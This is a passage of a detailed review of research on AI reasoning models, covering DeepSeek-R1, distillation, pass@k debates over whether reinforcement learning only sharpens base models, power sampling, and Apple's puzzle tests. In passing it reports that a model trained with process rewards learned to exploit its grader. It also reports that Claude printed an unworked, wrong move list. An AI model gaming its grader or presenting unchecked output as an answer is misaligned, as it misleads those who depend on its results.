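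DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a skill that nobody had taught the model, writing that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". They also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the responses had become much longer and the list includes ordinary words like "but" and "however". The change in "wait" is stronger evidence, because the word hardly appeared early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the length limit at close to the same point, which may have contributed.

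Liu and colleagues then tested whether self-correction was new. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 MATH problems. It already wrote "Aha!" in one solution and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in another. Reinforcement learning had made self-correction more frequent but had not created it. They also found that R1-Zero's responses with self-correction were not necessarily more accurate. A model may self-correct more on the problems that are hardest for it, so this doesn't show that self-correction is useless.

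The base model probably learned the habit from its pretraining data. DeepSeek says the data contained much written reasoning in mathematics and programming, and some of the web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. But the model cannot have copied o1, because its data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version.

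The "aha moment" is poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates new behavior. The rise in accuracy is much better evidence that reinforcement learning can turn an occasional behavior into an effective method. Xiang and colleagues had thought that reinforcement learning alone was unlikely to teach the models of the time to search within a chain of thought. R1-Zero's results are evidence against that view, although its base model could already reconsider its reasoning.

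### How much the base model matters

DeepSeek first tried this training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers got longer, the extra text was repetition rather than reasoning. The method worked well on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that a base model needs enough capacity, but the result for Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the right pretraining can partly make up for small size. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained little from reinforcement learning until they had trained it on more mathematical text.

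The prompt template can also make a base model look less capable than it is. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the problems in a MATH test set when given only the question, but none when the question was put in DeepSeek's template. A smaller version averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests without a template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's, and reinforcement learning could raise it to about 40% from either starting point. Researchers who measured only from the lower score would credit reinforcement learning with a gain of 32 points, when 25 of them only made up for the template's effect. This objection applies less to R1-Zero, since the template made DeepSeek-V3-Base more likely to answer questions.

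### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same chain of thought. To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table shows how many hard problems the model solved after each stage on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | Hard problems solved |
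|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 17.1% |
| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of thought | 23.2% |
| 2. Reasoning | Reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 30.4% |
| 3. Fine-tuning | Trained the base model again on about 600,000 reasoning examples, sampled mostly from the stage 2 model, and 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks | 33.2% |
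| 4. All tasks | Reinforcement learning with rules for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | 34.4% |

Stage 3 is close to one round of expert iteration, because DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. The examples for stage 1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and had a language model rewrite the rest using those as examples. People then checked the results.

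In its chains of thought, R1 often writes "I" and sounds like a person thinking aloud, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek gave R1 this style for the sake of its users, and warns that the vivid reasoning comes mainly from "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 79.2% of the o1 version that OpenAI released in December 2024. The extra training stages made R1 only slightly better than R1-Zero at mathematics but a good deal better at programming. AIME 2024 took place before the cutoff for DeepSeek's pretraining data. The company removed text that matched test questions, but it could have missed paraphrases. However, on China's 2024 high-school olympiad, which came after the cutoff, R1 scored 78.8% and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, scored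 43.2%, so leaked answers probably don't explain much of the gain.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour per processor. This excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which took far more computation. In terms of computation, R1 was therefore still mostly a product of pretraining, though the fairly cheap training added afterward made a large difference to its performance.

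### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, without using reinforcement learning on them. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%.

DeepSeek tested whether the small models could have learned as much without distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and compared the result with the distilled version of the same model.

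| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Training a model to copy a stronger one worked much better than training it by trial and error. The distilled models write long chains of thought and score like reasoning models, yet five of the six started from base models and learned only by predicting the next token of existing text. This makes it awkward to define a new paradigm by its training objective. A critic who exempts R1 from an old objection because it learned from rewards can't exempt these five for that reason. The sixth and largest started from a Llama chat model that Meta had already tuned on human preferences. Distilled models may also be less robust than models with their own reinforcement learning, which would help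 explain why the 32-billion-parameter one did so much worse than QwQ-32B on disguised Blocksworld puzzles.

### Tree search and process rewards

DeepSeek also tried the methods that many people had guessed were behind o1. One was Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero used, with a value model, a second network that rated partial answers. DeepSeek trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the process.

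DeepSeek's attempt at AlphaZero-style search ran into two problems. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess position has legal moves, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, which could leave the search stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model good enough to judge individual steps. The search could improve answers with an already trained value model, but DeepSeek could not get the language model and the value model to keep improving each other, the process that had made AlphaZero so strong.

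Process reward models, which grade every step of a solution, were also unsuccessful. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They still considered these graders useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

R1 shows that a strong reasoning model does not need a search program, which removes the main reason for assuming that o1 and o3 had one. R1 does not show how OpenAI produced o3's ARC scores, since OpenAI may have solved problems that DeepSeek could not. DeepSeek wrote that its failures did not rule out these methods. Researchers have kept trying to use trees in training, as in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

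Other uses of test-time compute still improve R1's results. A majority vote over 64 answers raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 was correct for 90.0% of the problems. DeepSeek notes that R1 sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning and does not recover, in which case starting again helps more than reasoning for longer.

### Kimi k1.5

A similar result from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, makes DeepSeek's more convincing. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes a reasoning model that scored 77.5% on AIME and was trained without tree search, a value network or a process reward model. Unlike R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 doesn't test whether reinforcement learning is enough without examples, because Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought. But it is independent evidence that a model can reach o1's level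 in mathematics without a search program.

Du and colleagues also argue that a long chain of thought can carry out an implicit search. A search requires a record of the options already explored. A language model's earlier attempts remain in its context as text, so it needs no separate program to track them.

### Experiments on the same models

Only OpenAI could compare o1 before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek let anyone make this comparison for its own models by releasing DeepSeek-V3-Base as well as R1-Zero and R1. This allowed Liu and colleagues to run the base model themselves and look for the "aha moment" in it. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for the Nature publication. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* calls this a rarity for an AI company.

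The release was incomplete. In April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's chains of thought, still described the sources of R1-Zero's training problems as unknown. But the method was clear enough for *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) to apply it to a range of other open base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also used GPT-4o to look for signs of backtracking and verification in the models' answers, which is more informative than counting the word "wait". In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" and said that almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to it.

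After DeepSeek-R1's release, critics and proponents could give the same problems hundreds of times to a base model and the reasoning model made from it, then count how many each solved at least once. Previously, they had to argue about a hidden chain of thought or a graph without numbers on its axis.

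## Evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, April 2025 to November 2026

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a large comparison of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They let each model try each problem up to 1,024 times. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The researchers concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones.

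### Counting problems solved at least once

Pass@k, which Singh and colleagues had also used for ReST-EM, helps to separate how many problems a model can solve at all from how reliably it solves them. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

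pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 50%.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.1 and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

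| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% |
| 13 | 49% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve problem B, and the base model scores higher when both models get 14 or more attempts.

### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues mostly used models that others had already trained. For mathematics, they took the SimpleRL-Zoo versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), which had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems with a reward only for correct answers. They added two open models that do well on AIME: Oat-Zero, from Liu and colleagues' study of R1-Zero, and DAPO-32B.

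Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The sampling temperature was 0.6, which made likely tokens somewhat more likely to be chosen. A top-p of 0.95 excluded the least likely tokens, which together had about 5% of the probability. The researchers sampled 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC23.

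The base models' curves started lower, rose faster and ended higher. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 questions, at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but its base model eventually caught up. The curves also crossed in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although those comparisons started from fine-tuned models rather than base models.

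In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
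| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

From step 150 onward, the model gained 16 points on the problems it was training on but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. This looks like overfitting to a small training set, so it may be weak evidence about training on a larger one. The base model's advantage was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. At step 150, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three of the six training algorithms in the paper slightly beat the base model on the new problems.

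With all six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 on the new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if this training only sharpens the base model, these algorithms left room for much more sharpening.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model makes the first successes possible but also limits the training. Responses unlike those it normally produces are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back towards its normal responses. AlphaZero did not have this constraint because it started without a pretrained model.

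### Whether the solutions were already there

The researchers also compared which problems each model solved, because a base model with higher average coverage could still miss problems that the trained model solves. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

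They also checked whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

where T is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and more predictable texts have lower values. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions.

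This is weak evidence that the base model already had every line of reasoning. The test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model is very unlikely to produce a crucial step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

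A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning, as it sometimes did in STaR, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one valid chain for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

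One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct shows why such checks are difficult. In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and everyone owns candy. There are 437 people who own exactly two of these things and 234 who own exactly three. The question is how many people own all four. The base model rejects its first two results as impossible and starts again each time. On the third try it uses the right equation, but it adds the four groups up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, giving the correct answer, 73. The base model could detect impossible results without any reinforcement learning, but it reached the correct answer partly by luck.

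Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought, and the distilled model scored much higher at every k. So pass@k can detect when a model becomes able to solve more problems, and small models can make that gain, which in these experiments came from a stronger teacher.

### Lucky answers

In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues, a group led by Microsoft Research Asia, argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the base models' high scores at large k came partly from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The group proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of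 thought are correct.

The researchers compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. There were too many chains of thought to read, so a distilled 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended.

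The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too different from DAPO's training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

They also proved that rewarding only the final answer favors valid reasoning, as long as valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 10%. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation is about 0.44. Under GRPO, a valid chain has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 1.5, and an invalid one about −0.4.

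The proof is compatible with sharpening, since the model in the example could already write valid chains of reasoning. The experiment is the better argument against Yue and colleagues, but it depends on the judge. Chains had to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may have rejected some base-model solutions that were correct but too brief. Lucky answers also cannot explain why the curves cross in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

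When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the start. The model also began to solve some training questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers to the easier questions still rested on flawed reasoning.

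### New problems hidden behind lost ones

Pass@k falls when a model loses more problems than it gains, so a model whose pass@k has fallen may still have gained some. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem in each pass.

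They argue that most of this training could not have improved pass@256. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the best estimate of p is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but this score has almost no room to improve. The training can still concentrate probability on a few solutions, reducing the variety that harder problems need. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

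Chen and colleagues then tracked 976 problems that were not in the training data. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. At epoch 2, the trained model solved 70 of these 265 at least once. At epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of the gains are surely due to chance, since the base model would also solve a few of the 265 problems in another 256 attempts. If a problem's difficulty has not changed, a single success is equally likely to come before or after training, but five successes would all come after training only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. The evidence that the model lost abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gained them.

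The researchers also trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes that attempt less likely and other approaches more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. However, the model could already solve many of these problems with more attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256.

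They turned this idea into a practical method that gives most weight to problems with no successes and skips those with four or more. The table compares it with plain reinforcement learning that uses every problem.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | Selective, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Plain, pass@256 | Selective, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
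| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The loss of coverage is evidently avoidable. The evidence for a gain in coverage is less clear, because the only large gain is on AIME 2025, where 10 percentage points amount to three problems.

### Matching reinforcement learning without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's probabilities, it should be possible to sharpen them directly and get a similar result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It uses no training, no answer key and no verifier. If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes a complete text x, power sampling aims to write it with a probability proportional to

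p(x)^α

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Developers already sharpen models by lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power. This sounds like the same thing but can have the opposite effect. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are six possible endings, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.1. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. With α = 4, sharpening one token at a time gives

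P(A) = 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 84%

whereas sharpening complete answers gives

P(B) = 0.4⁴ / (6 × 0.1⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 98%

Low-temperature sampling picks A because it is the likelier token, while power sampling picks B because it leads to the likeliest complete answer. Power sampling could help with reasoning if the likelier first step leaves the model's probability spread over many continuations, while a less likely step leads to a solution with a high-probability continuation.

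Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result with a standard statistical procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes the next 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The program compares the two versions and tends to keep the one that the base model considers more probable. A correction allows for how likely the model was to propose each version.
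4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next 192 tokens.

This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. The GRPO models were trained on MATH problems, but HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
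| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in programming. It also kept the variety of the base model's outputs. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

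These results support sharpening, but the models trained with reinforcement learning that were used for comparison were not very strong. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that the Qwen model gained on MATH-500. GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini in mathematics and made it worse at programming, so beating GRPO on that model is weak evidence about successful reinforcement learning. The comparison included no training run on the scale of R1's.

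In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) made the method more than ten times faster. They showed that power sampling is the same as low-temperature sampling with an extra factor for each token. The factor measures how concentrated the probability is among the token's possible continuations. In the example above, it is 6 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.005 for A and 1 for B, which is enough to reverse the choice. Their program estimates the factor by sampling a few continuations of each promising token.

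In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, statisticians at Lancaster University, questioned whether any of these programs really do power sampling. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they found that with a realistic amount of computation, the programs do not come close to sampling text with the intended probabilities. The programs mostly keep whichever text is most probable, and changing α makes little difference.

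A much simpler program did almost as well as a recent power sampler. It ran 16 low-temperature attempts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the four most probable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with this method, 70.6% with the power sampler, and 63.1% with low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the intended probabilities more closely. This raised the MATH-500 score of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with the power sampler. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving answers that were too short. Short texts have an advantage because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. The approximate samplers had avoided this problem because they did not match the intended probabilities accurately.

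The critique undermines the mathematical explanation of power sampling more than it undermines the case for sharpening. If anything, it shows that an even cruder method can get better answers from a base model without rewards. But it also found that mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the chat model's pass@k at large k, apparently by making some rare solutions more common. A rise in pass@k after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove a new ability either.

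### Models with known pretraining data

Alibaba has not published the pretraining data for its Qwen models, so researchers cannot check what it contains. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Their data included three collections of solved mathematics problems, two with solutions written as programs in different styles and one with solutions in ordinary language. Because of these differences, the researchers could tell which collection a model's answer resembled.

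During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a small model that had learned all three styles came to use almost only one of them within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during this change, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end.

During reinforcement learning, models usually settled on the style that was initially most accurate, even if another was more common. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one program style and 28% in a more accurate one, then switched to the more accurate one. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the pretraining data, the model settled on that first style instead, and its overall accuracy dropped. The larger models settled on ordinary language, although it was initially their least common style.

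This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can work by selecting among habits from pretraining, since the researchers knew where the habits came from. Selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, however, because a model pretrained on only one of the collections also improved, and training on GSM8K also brought gains on harder problems. The models were too small to show whether the same process would produce the long, self-correcting chains of thought in R1.

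### Looking for change inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked at models' activations, the numbers that a network computes in each layer. They used 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They took the model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, inserted an arithmetic mistake into an early step, such as adding 3 to a number, and let the model continue. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistake from the activations.

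The probes' accuracy hardly changed during training. For the added 3, the score ranged from 0.80 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a variation within the margin of error. Another probe, meant to tell early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the token that gave the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning tokens. Bangera and Gupta concluded that training had changed the model's output without changing how it represents mistakes in its reasoning.

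The title claims more than this experiment can support. The training improved pass@1 only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may not have been much internal change to find. The first saved version came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so any earlier change would not show up. In Wen and colleagues' much larger model, valid reasoning on AIME 2024 had improved noticeably within 20 steps. A model might also learn to make better use of a signal it already had, for example by going back when it detects a mistake. The probes would miss that because they only test whether the signal is present.

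Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% on 128 problems, a difference of about three problems. Bangera and Gupta take this rise as proof that the model already had the knowledge, while Yue and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a fall in pass@k. The starting figure does show that the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts. But the change in pass@k can't test whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the model if both a rise and a fall count as evidence that it does.

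### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters and many had 7 billion or fewer, compared with 671 billion for R1. Size could matter, since DeepSeek's own small models had gained little from its method. The training runs were also short, with Yue and colleagues' own lasting 450 steps and Chen and colleagues' 140, whereas R1-Zero was still improving after step 8,200. Longer training could also make a difference, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more of it would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

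Even 1,024 attempts can also miss something a base model is able to write. If the model writes a certain proof once in a million attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of writing it in 1,024. A reasoning model that wrote the proof half the time would seem to have a new ability, even though the base model could already produce it in principle. Taken to the extreme, this argument makes sharpening impossible to refute, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. An untrained AlphaZero could also have played a perfect game by luck, but few people would say that its training only made it more consistent. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on their base models having succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

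The small-model results show that a large rise in single-attempt accuracy does not by itself establish a new ability. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 could come entirely from problems that DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved occasionally. Checking this would require many attempts by the base model at each problem, and none of these studies tested that model. Small models are more useful for testing whether reinforcement learning can ever teach a procedure that the base model almost never produces, because one clear success would show that it can.

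## The "Illusion of Thinking" paper and the Olympiad gold medals, June and July 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. Six weeks later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their reasoning models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still described "intellectual whiplash" over how to interpret such models.

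### Puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on mathematics. They gave both kinds the same number of tokens, so the ordinary models could make more attempts. On 500 MATH problems, the two kinds solved about as many problems at least once, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On AIME 2024 the reasoning models were ahead, and on AIME 2025 the gap was wider. The researchers could not tell whether reasoning helped more on the newer exam or whether fewer of its answers had leaked into the training data. They switched to four puzzles whose size they could set:

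- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty cell, by sliding a checker forward or jumping it over one of the other color.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
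- **Blocks World:** a version of the Blocksworld task that Kambhampati's group had used.

The solution to the Tower of Hanoi gets long quickly as discs are added. Solving it with n discs means moving the top n − 1 discs out of the way, moving the largest disc, and then moving the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

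On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better, even when the ordinary models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, although V3, the ordinary model compared with R1, is not R1's base model. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

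The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but only up to about the size at which the models began to fail. Beyond that size the chains got shorter, even though most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Why accuracy fell to zero

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to Lawsen. A 15-disc puzzle needs 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the answer would take some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit, so no model could have passed. Apple's revised paper drops the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

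This objection does not explain the collapse, which starts at seven or eight discs. Eight discs require 255 moves, and listing them takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggested that models stop early because they predict the list will be too long.

The evidence for this is good from nine discs upward. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports a rerun in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. This behavior probably explains much of the shortened thinking. The post describes it as good judgment, though leaving out the wrong list would have been better.

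With eight discs, the models mostly attempted the puzzle but made mistakes. R1 solved 18.2% of these puzzles, about what we would expect if it got one move in 150 wrong. The table shows the results the same error rate would produce with other numbers of discs.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
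| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that never got worse at single moves would still seem to fail suddenly as discs were added. Apple's researchers pointed out that with ten discs the first mistake typically comes within about 100 moves, and they were right that the models were not running out of room for output. But a constant error rate of one in 150 moves would also produce a first mistake at about that point.

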